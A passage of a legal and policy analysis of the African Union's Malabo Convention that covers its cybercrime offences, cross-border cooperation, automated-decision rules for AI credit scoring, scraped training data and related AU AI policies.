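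The Protocol does more than the Convention for buyers and cross-border trade. Article 27 requires states to ensure that consumers can return defective goods for a refund or replacement. Article 19 requires states to arrange mutual recognition of electronic signatures and invoices, and Article 6 bans customs duties on digital products that originate in other State Parties. The Convention is stricter on marketing, because Article 28 of the Protocol lets a state choose between requiring consent, requiring an opt-out and reducing unwanted messages in some other way. A state can comply with both treaties by applying the stricter rule on each point. Article 44 of the Protocol settles conflicts with other free trade protocols but not with the Convention.

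The AfCFTA's Digital Trade Protocol is very probably not in force. It needs 22 ratifications, and Chitongo (2026), in *AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol*, found no date of entry into force in the AU's treaty register in early December 2026. The register is weak evidence, because it also lacked a date for the Malabo Convention long after that convention took effect. Stronger evidence is that a forum in July put faster ratification first among its demands, according to the AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Forum Closes in Lagos with Eight Calls to Action* (2026). Once the Protocol is in force, states will have five years to align their laws with it.

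### Cybersecurity: duties to prepare and protect

Articles 24 to 28 cover preparing for attacks and protecting computer systems. Each State Party must adopt a national cybersecurity policy and strategy, make an institution responsible for it and arrange a response to incidents. It must also identify the sectors that matter most to national security and the economy, and propose heavier penalties for attacks on their systems. Article 26 adds training, public awareness and partnerships with companies.

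These duties are hard to breach, because several let the state choose whatever measures it "deems necessary". They also don't require a power company or hospital to report an attack. For its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), INTERPOL, the international police organisation, surveyed 36 African countries, and 89 per cent of them described underreporting as a pervasive problem. The report names only five countries with disclosure deadlines: 24 hours in Ghana and 72 hours in Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Mauritius. Of these five, only Ghana and Mauritius were State Parties to the Convention in July 2024.

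Joining the Convention has not ensured basic protection. In December 2024, eighteen months after the Convention became binding on Namibia, attackers exposed about 500,000 customer records at the national telecoms provider. In one passage INTERPOL blames an administrative portal left open to the internet, and in another it blames unpatched software.

The most demanding security rule is in Article 29(1)(g), among the criminal provisions. It requires states to make vendors of information and communication technology have independent experts test their products for vulnerabilities, and tell consumers about any weaknesses and the recommended fixes. This could help buyers of cheap routers and phones, who can't test the devices themselves. But the rule has no threshold, so it applies to both a multinational and a student selling a small app in Kigali. It also sets no timetable for disclosure, so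 a vendor could alert attackers to a flaw before customers can install the fix.

The Malabo Convention does not explicitly protect independent security researchers. Article 29(1)(h) makes it a crime to "unlawfully" produce or possess programs designed to commit offences, and researchers often need such programs. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention expressly exempts authorised testing. Under the Malabo Convention, researchers have to rely on the word "unlawfully" and on national law for protection.

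### Cybercrime: what states must punish

Articles 29 to 31 list acts that states must make criminal and powers that investigators must have. The main offences are:

- attacks on systems: entering a computer without authorisation, disrupting it, damaging its data, or supplying tools and passwords for such attacks (Article 29(1));
- misuse of data: intercepting private transmissions, forging data, knowingly using stolen data or committing fraud by manipulating data (Article 29(2));
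- illegal content: child sexual abuse images, pornography made available to minors, racist material, certain threats and insults, and denial or justification of genocide (Article 29(3));
- older crimes in digital form: theft, fraud, extortion and blackmail involving computer data (Article 30).

The Council of Europe's *Comparative analysis of the Malabo Convention of the African Union* (2016) finds that most of these offences are largely compatible with the Budapest Convention, but that almost all of them lack a proper requirement of intent. Article 29(1)(d), for example, covers anyone who hinders the functioning of a computer system. Read literally, this includes a technician who shuts down a server for repairs. Other offences require "fraudulent" conduct, which may be too narrow because an English-speaking court might demand proof of deceit, whereas the French *frauduleux* can simply mean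 illegal. National parliaments can fix both problems by punishing acts done intentionally and without right, but the Convention does not require them to.

### Free expression and surveillance

Article 29(3) makes it an offence to create, download or disseminate "ideas or theories of racist or xenophobic nature" through a computer system. Article 1 limits this to material that advocates, encourages or incites hatred, discrimination or violence. A colonial pamphlet may well meet that definition, and a historian who downloads one could be at risk, because the offence has no exception for research or journalism and does not depend on why someone downloads the material.

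The Convention's offence of online insult covers only insults aimed at people because they belong to a group distinguished by race, colour, descent, origin, religion or political opinion, so calling a minister a thief is not enough. Including political opinion is dangerous because a government could prosecute someone for mocking the ruling party's supporters as a group. The parallel offence of threatening people online does not list political opinion. The additional protocol to the Budapest Convention has a similar insult offence that also omits political opinion, and states can join the main treaty without accepting that protocol.

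Governments have already used cybercrime laws broadly. Chatham House notes that a regional court ruled in 2020 that Nigeria's Cybercrime Act contained provisions that could restrict free expression and privacy. Nigeria had not signed the Convention then, so the Convention did not oblige it to pass them, but the case shows how governments may use the leeway that vague offences give them.

The surveillance objection concerns Article 31(3)(e), which lets an investigating judge record the content of specific communications in real time, or compel a service provider to record it, "where information needs so require". The article doesn't limit this power to serious crimes, cap its duration or require anyone to tell the target afterwards. Article 31(3)(d) sets a two-year limit on orders to preserve stored data, which are far less intrusive.

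The judge's role is a safeguard, and so is the limit to "specific communications", which rules out recording everyone's calls. The Zimbabwean's complaint that the Convention requires no judicial oversight is therefore wrong about interception. But in French-style legal systems, the investigating judge leads the inquiry and wants the evidence, so is not ideal for deciding whether intercepting calls is justified. Ghana and Zambia, whose legal systems follow the English model, have no investigating judges and must give the power to someone else.

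The best defence of the Convention is Article 25(3), which requires each state to ensure that its cybersecurity laws do not infringe rights under its constitution and international treaties. It names free expression, privacy and a fair hearing. The mention of privacy matters because the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights has no express right to it. The Council of Europe's comparison overlooks this clause when it marks safeguards for investigative powers as missing altogether. Courts can use Article 25(3) to read the insult offence narrowly, but it is too general to establish how serious a crime must be before a judge may order a wiretap.

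### Cooperation across borders

Article 28 does little to make states help each other investigate, and the Convention does not oblige any state to answer another's request for evidence. States without agreements on mutual legal assistance must "encourage the signing" of such agreements, which must respect dual criminality, the condition that the act be a crime in both states. All parties must also encourage the creation of emergency response teams that exchange information on threats, and use existing channels of cooperation.

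The Budapest Convention, open for signature since 2001, has much more detailed rules:

| Matter | Malabo Convention | Budapest Convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order to preserve stored data | Article 31(3)(d) | Article 16 |
| Order to hand over stored data | None | Article 18 |
| Which state may try a case | None | Article 22 |
| Extradition | None | Article 24 |
| Assistance to another state's investigators | Encouragement to sign agreements | Articles 25 to 34 |
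| Contact point open day and night | None | Article 35 |

Suppose an investigator in Zambia traces stolen money to a server in Côte d'Ivoire, where the hosting company deletes its logs after a month. Under the Malabo Convention, she would need a separate agreement between the two countries or the goodwill of the Ivorian authorities to get the logs. Under the Budapest Convention, she could ask a contact point that night to have them preserved, and then send a formal request for them.

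The Council of Europe concludes that the Malabo Convention has limited value as a criminal justice instrument, and advises African states to follow the Budapest Convention from the start when they draft laws. The Council runs the Budapest Convention and has an interest in recruiting members to it, but the text of the Malabo Convention largely supports the Council's finding on cooperation. The Council overstates its comparison only in claiming that the Malabo Convention has no provisions on cooperation.

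The Malabo Convention frames one power more broadly than the Budapest Convention does. Article 31(3)(a) lets a court use one computer to search another if the data can be reached from the first, and the data may be in the territory of "a State Party", not necessarily the court's own. A Zambian court might read this as permission to open files in Côte d'Ivoire without asking. The Budapest Convention allows such cross-border access only if the data are public or someone entitled to disclose them consents.

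States can also join the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024 and which opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. It emphasizes cooperation and technical help for developing countries, and will enter into force after 40 ratifications. According to Chatham House, several African countries cited the inadequacy of the Malabo Convention during the negotiations as a reason for supporting the UN convention.

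Twenty-one African states had signed the UN treaty within a week of its opening, and INTERPOL's June 2026 report gives the same number. Neither that report nor the source for the earlier count mentions an African ratification. Both count 13 African parties to the Budapest Convention, up from one, Mauritius, in August 2016. But joining that convention does not guarantee quick help, as INTERPOL finds that African parties use its 24/7 contact points inconsistently.

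### AI-aided crime

The 2014 offences cover most AI-aided fraud well, because they describe what the offender does and rarely the tool he uses. For example, a finance clerk in Dakar might receive an email in her director's style, then a call in a cloned version of his voice, and transfer the company's money. Article 30(1)(a) requires Senegal to punish fraud involving computer data, and Article 30(1)(b) makes the use of digital technology an aggravating circumstance. Criminals also use AI to invent identities and open bank accounts with them. Article 29(2)(b) covers this as forgery, since it punishes creating false data so that others will act on them as authentic.

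The clearest gap concerns sexual deepfakes of adults. Article 30 makes it an offence to use such an image for blackmail, but nothing in the Convention makes it an offence to publish one only to humiliate someone. The UN treaty includes an offence of spreading intimate images without consent.

Article 1 of the Convention already covers computer-generated sexual images of children and any depiction "created, adapted, or modified to appear that a minor is engaging" in sexual conduct. This clearly includes an altered photograph of a real child. It is less clear whether it includes an image of a child who does not exist, because Article 1 defines a minor as a human being under eighteen. The Council of Europe argues that the definition omits "realistic images representing a minor" and so leaves some material, such as cartoons, unpunished. This reading seems too narrow for photorealistic AI images,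 because the words "to appear" make the appearance decisive. A state that wants certainty should still name wholly synthetic images in its own law.

INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa", and allAfrica repeated the figure, but the full report seems to support a much weaker claim. The 55 per cent combines 47 per cent "occasionally" and 8 per cent "frequently", on a scale that also included "rarely" and "never". These shares match 17 and 3 of the 36 countries that answered, so the figure probably means that police in just over half of those countries see AI used in cybercrime at least occasionally.

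Reported losses rose from 192 million US dollars to 484 million between 2024 and 2025, and the number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. INTERPOL takes these figures from a Microsoft report. Better reporting could explain part of the increase. INTERPOL estimates that total direct damage in 2025 was at least 5 billion dollars, about ten times the reported losses.

### Treaties or readiness

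Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu argues in allAfrica that Africa lacks readiness more than treaties. He points out that a single fraud may leave evidence with a mobile-money provider, a bank, a telecoms company and a cryptocurrency exchange in different countries, and that criminals move the money while investigators wait for answers. He proposes regular continental exercises modelled on NATO's Locked Shields, in which about 4,000 people from 41 countries defended simulated systems in 2026.

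INTERPOL's survey strongly supports this argument. Of the countries that answered, 83 per cent have dedicated cybercrime laws, and 17 countries passed or amended such laws in 2025. Yet 94 per cent of agencies lack sufficient digital forensics tools, and only 17 per cent of countries have cybercrime units with more than 100 staff. Most agencies (92 per cent) name a lack of technical expertise as the main barrier to using AI tools themselves.

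The evidence from police operations is harder to interpret. For Operation Serengeti 2.0, INTERPOL's 2026 report gives 120 arrests and dates the operation to early 2025, while Skweyiya-Gushu cites 1,209 arrests and dates it to the middle of the year. Both accounts describe police in several countries working together to break up criminal networks, so they disagree more about the scale of the operation's success than about whether it succeeded.

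But countries need treaties as well as readiness. In the same survey, 89 per cent of respondents called cross-border cooperation the most significant barrier to investigations. Half the countries reported serious difficulties in cases spanning several jurisdictions, citing inconsistent definitions of crimes, differing rules on keeping data and the lack of a procedure for urgent requests. More staff and better laboratories would help the Zambian investigator analyse the Ivorian server's logs, but she would still need a legal way to stop the hosting company from deleting them.

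## What the data rules require of AI systems

The Convention never mentions artificial intelligence. Apart from the duty on vendors to test their products and the offences that cover AI-aided crime, it applies to AI systems only when they process personal data, and it treats that processing like any other. The data protection chapter therefore covers a model that predicts whether a particular farmer will repay a loan, but not one that forecasts rainfall from satellite images. Only Article 14(5) specifically addresses automated decisions about people.

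### Article 14(5), condition by condition

In the text the African Union adopted, Article 14(5) bans a decision about a person only if it meets three conditions.

The decision must produce legal effects or affect the person "significantly" and "to a substantial degree". That repetition gives a court some reason to set a high threshold for impact. Cancelling a residence permit has legal effects. Refusing a loan usually doesn't change anyone's legal rights, so it must qualify by its impact. Refusing a mortgage surely qualifies, but refusing a ten-dollar advance on a phone bill may not.

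For the ban to apply, the decision must also rest solely on automated processing intended to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of the person. A program that ranks children for school places by predicted exam results evaluates them, but one that allots the places by lottery does not, so the ban does not apply to it.

This wording closely follows Article 15 of the EU directive of 1995, which gave performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct as examples of personal aspects. The Convention omits the examples, but a court that looks at the model for the rule will find credit scoring there. The directive also had exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, and the Convention omits those too. Article 22 of the GDPR, the directive's successor, differs from the Convention as follows:

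| Point | Convention | GDPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exception for consent | None stated | Yes, if explicit |
| Exception for contracts | None stated | Yes, if the decision is necessary for the contract |
| Exception in national law | None stated | Yes, with safeguards |
| Right to human review | None | Yes, under the consent and contract exceptions |
| Notice that a computer decides alone | None | Yes, under Articles 13 and 14 |
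| Explanation | No express right | Meaningful information about the logic involved, under Article 15 |

Read literally, the Convention is therefore stricter than the GDPR. It bans instant loan decisions even if the customer asks for one, and it bans both approvals and refusals if the loan is significant enough. The ten exceptions for sensitive data don't apply here, because they lift only the prohibition in Article 14(1). The drafters probably did not intend to outlaw instant lending, and a government that wants to allow it will be tempted to write exceptions into national law.

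The Convention offers weaker protection after an automated decision has been made. Someone refused by a computer can complain to the protection authority but cannot demand that a human reconsider the case. The nearest thing to a right to an explanation is Article 17(a), which lets people request information that would enable them to "evaluate and object to the processing". An authority could read this as requiring disclosure of the main factors behind a score, since nobody can evaluate a score without knowing them.

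The rule's scope is also unclear because it appears in Article 14, whose heading refers only to "sensitive data". On a narrow reading, the ban would cover decisions based on health, religion or ethnic origin but not those based on income and repayment history, so it would not apply to most credit scoring. It might still apply to some, because Article 14(1) covers processing that reveals sensitive facts, and a model can infer an illness from pharmacy purchases.

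Paragraph 5, the rule on automated decisions, is better read as covering all personal data, not only sensitive data. It refers to "data" without qualification, and the same article contains the rule on transfers abroad, which nobody would sensibly limit to sensitive data. Articles 10 and 16 require controllers to disclose planned transfers of any personal data. A legislature can remove the doubt by putting the rule on automated decisions in a separate article.

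### A loan application in Kigali

Suppose Aline, a market trader in Kigali, applies for a large business loan through an app. The lender sends her income, national identity number and repayment history to a scoring model on a server in Virginia, and her application is rejected in the app within seconds. Assume Rwandan law contains only the Convention's rules.

The lender needs the authority's permission before it starts, because it processes national identity numbers. Its application must include a general description of what the processing does, so the authority should learn that the system scores people.

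The lender does not need Aline's consent for the data on her application form, because Article 13 allows processing that is necessary for steps she requests before entering into a contract. But if the app also copies her phone contacts to check whether her friends repay their debts, the lender has no ground for using the friends' data, since they have not asked for a loan or agreed to anything.

The lender must notify Aline of the transfer to the United States, but it does not have to tell her that no human will look at her application.

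The refusal breaches Article 14(5), and a consent box in the app would not change that. If Aline complains, the authority can order the lender to stop and can fine it if it continues, but neither step would get her application reconsidered.

The United States has no general federal data protection law, so the lender would also struggle to show that data transferred to Virginia is adequately protected, and would have to ask for authorisation. The lender could avoid the transfer rule by moving the model to a server in any AU member state.

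Suppose the lender's file wrongly shows an unpaid debt. Aline can demand a correction under Article 19. The Convention does not expressly require a new score, but the old score is personal data about her, and it is hard to call accurate if it was calculated from a false debt. She has a much weaker case if every fact in the file is right and she only disagrees with the prediction, because a 30 per cent estimated risk of default is not false just because she would have repaid.

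### A clerk, a buyer and the police

If a clerk must approve each refusal, the lender can say that the decision is no longer solely automated. Whether that is right should depend on what the clerk does. Article 14(5) concerns what a decision is based on, and a clerk who approves 400 scores a day without opening a file adds nothing to that basis. European regulators require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. The Convention has no such requirement, but its authorities may audit processing and could check how often clerks overrule the score.

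The lender might also sell Aline's score to a phone company, which then refuses her a contract because of it. The lender could argue that it made no decision about the contract, and the phone company could argue that it evaluated nobody. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that the score itself is an automated decision if the buyer relies heavily on it. The Convention's similar wording would support the same result, but the judgment does not bind African courts. Whether or not they follow it, the lender may not use Aline's data in a way incompatible with the purpose for which it collected them, and it must let her object before it first passes them to a third party.

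Article 14(5) does little to limit police face recognition, because matching a face to a name identifies a person but arguably doesn't evaluate them, and an officer normally decides whether to make an arrest. Two other rules are stronger. Processing biometric data requires authorisation, and government processing related to crime requires a law or regulation made after the authority has given advice. National law can create exceptions to both. Police in Uganda, which was not a State Party in July 2024, said that face recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025). Activists there feared that the government would use the cameras against its opponents.

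Akana and King'ori report in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy* that authorities in Senegal and Morocco have taken administrative action against the use of face recognition. Neither authority needed the Convention to act, since Senegal's data protection law predates it and Morocco had not joined it by July 2024.

In *Madhewoo v The State of Mauritius* (2015), a citizen challenged the fingerprint requirement for a new national identity card. The Supreme Court of Mauritius accepted that the state could take fingerprints for the card, but held that storing them in a database under the existing legal safeguards was unconstitutional. The Convention was not binding in the case, since Mauritius acceded only in 2018. A police database of faces raises the same question about storage, although the case did not involve AI. The Mauritian constitution gave stronger protection than the Convention,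 under which a regulation would be enough to set up such a database.

### Training on scraped data

Developers train many AI models on text and images scraped from the internet, which include the names, photographs and opinions of real people. Collecting and storing this material counts as processing, so it needs a legal ground under Article 13.

In Europe, developers often rely on legitimate interests, a ground that lets them process data without consent if their interest outweighs the effect on the people concerned. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together EU regulators, accepted in December 2024 that this ground can cover AI training in some cases. The Convention has no such ground, and Article 15 uses the phrase "legitimate interest" only to describe the aims that linking data files should serve.

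The remaining grounds rarely apply. A company can't collect consent from millions of strangers, and it has no contract with them and no legal obligation to train a model. A university or ministry might argue that it is performing a public-interest task, such as building a speech model for Kinyarwanda. As the Convention is written, a private developer in a State Party has no clear ground for scraping personal data without consent, even if the model is harmless.

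This strictness mostly affects local developers. The Convention covers processing in the territory of a State Party, but *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) finds that well-resourced companies in the Global North produce most of the prominent models. A company that scrapes Rwandan websites and trains its model in California can argue that the Convention does not apply to it, while a start-up in Kigali doing the same work would break the law. A government could reduce this unfairness by extending its law to foreign companies. Adding a legitimate interests ground would also help the start-up, but it would depart from Article 13, whose list of grounds appears to be complete.

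Article 14(2)(a) lifts the ban on processing sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public". The ban therefore doesn't cover a woman's public post about her religion, but a developer still needs a ground under Article 13 to use it. If the exception were itself a ground, developers could use public posts about religion more freely than public posts about football, which makes no sense. The exception doesn't apply if a friend posted the information.

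Article 13 forbids companies from further processing the data they hold in ways that are incompatible with the original purpose. The Convention has no test for compatibility, so a telecoms company that records calls to handle complaints cannot safely use the recordings to train a voice model. It is also doubtful whether "training AI" is a specific enough purpose for collecting new data, especially for a general model that customers will use for tasks the developer cannot list.

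The Convention makes exceptions for processing done "solely" for research. A university linguist collecting interviews for a speech study could rely on them, but a company probably could not do so by calling its product team a research laboratory.

Article 19 gives people a right to have data erased if collecting it was prohibited, so a developer with no valid ground would have to delete a complainant's data from its training set. It is less clear whether the developer must also change the trained model. A model consists of numbers adjusted during training, and most of them cannot be traced to one person. But if a user can make the model produce someone's private phone number, there is a good argument that the developer still stores it. Retraining without the number would be expensive, but Article 19 also mentions blocking, which a filter on the model's answers might satisfy. The authority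 also has an emergency power to prohibit processing, which could cover use of the whole model.

### The AU's data and AI policies

The African Union (AU) has responded to newer technology with policy documents, without amending the Convention. Its *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022) urges states that have not ratified the Convention to do so as soon as possible, calling this "the foundational step for the harmonisation of data processing". It lists ratification among the steps that states can take regardless of their economic or technical capacity. It also recommends data portability and a body to oversee transfers of personal data within Africa, neither of which is in the Convention. According to Digital Policy Alert's *African Union adopted Data Policy Framework*, the framework also encourages privacy by design, meaning that developers build protection into a system from the start.

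*African Union's data policy framework and data protection in Africa* concludes that the Framework adds little and that states will probably ignore it as they ignored the Convention. The Convention has at least sixteen parties, so "ignored" is too strong, but the ratification record offers some support for the conclusion. Six states deposited instruments in the 29 months before the AU endorsed the Framework in February 2022, and five did so in the 29 months after.

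The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) lists the Convention among the policies it builds on. It calls enacting and fully implementing existing laws, including data protection laws, "a crucial first step" and asks states to look for gaps only after that. It also proposes a regional instrument on data transfers for AI "in line with the Malabo Convention", and public registers that list the AI systems in use and explain how to complain. A register could partly make up for the lack of notice to applicants like Aline.

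Okolo and Raji describe the Strategy as non-binding guidance that could lead to a binding regional instrument. Its first phase, for 2025 and 2026, covers governance structures, national strategies and fundraising. The core projects start in 2028, after a review in 2027.

Several initiatives have followed, not all of them from the AU:

- In April 2025, delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed a declaration that plans a framework for African open datasets and open AI models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed Africa Declaration*.
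- In July 2026, six French-speaking West African countries adopted a shared framework for governing AI. The advocacy organisation Niyel led the work, as Whitehead (2026), in *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework*, reports.
- In October 2026, AU member states approved a draft framework for health data that builds explicitly on the Convention. It would let countries share information while each keeps control of its national system. allAfrica's *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026) expects the AU to consider it in 2027.

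The health framework has the clearest connection to the Convention, and it could help to fill the gap on transfers within Africa.

Researchers on African AI governance broadly agree that binding rules are scarce. Okolo and Raji counted about 13 countries with AI strategies or draft policies in July 2025, and only five of these were State Parties to the Convention a year earlier. They describe African legislation on AI as at an early stage, with bills pending in Nigeria and Kenya. Akana and King'ori expect much of the regulation of AI to come from data protection law, but warn that national rules may diverge. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, reads the Strategy together with the Convention and asks how much the AU can influence global rules while others control the infrastructure. For example, Rwanda can forbid the transfer of data to the lender's server in Virginia,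 but it cannot inspect that server.

### What data law cannot reach

Harvard International Review's *The Transformative Impact of AI on African Union Policies* describes the GDPR as a rights law and the EU's AI Act as a product safety law. The Convention has no counterpart to the AI Act. It does not require developers to test whether a model gives dangerous medical advice or could help someone build a weapon. Its duty on vendors concerns security weaknesses, and a secure model can still give bad advice.

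Few African governments fill this gap themselves. Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8 per cent of the states measured had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. No African country had a dedicated AI safety institute when they wrote, and they propose founding one, along with safety tests in more than 25 African languages.

Some harms involve no personal data. Segun and colleagues describe an organisation that used ChatGPT to write comments meant to influence Ghana's presidential election. OpenAI banned the accounts, but an authority enforcing the Convention would have had little to investigate, because invented praise for a candidate need not use anyone's personal data. Nor do job losses from automation or water use by data centres need to involve such data.

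The Convention only partly covers discrimination. If a lender's model scores women lower than men with the same income, but the data is accurate and a person really reviews the decisions, the main remaining objection is that Article 13 requires fair processing. That requirement could support a complaint, but the Convention does not define "fair" or require anyone to test a model for bias.

Data protection law is probably still the most enforceable tool that African states have for AI. AI strategies are not binding, whereas most African countries have a working data protection authority. Akana and King'ori found few AI-specific enforcement actions to examine, so this assessment rests more on the authorities' powers than on their record. Those powers fit ordinary cases well. An authority can check whether the Kigali lender had authorisation, what it told applicants and whether a clerk ever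 changed a result, all without understanding how the model calculates a score.
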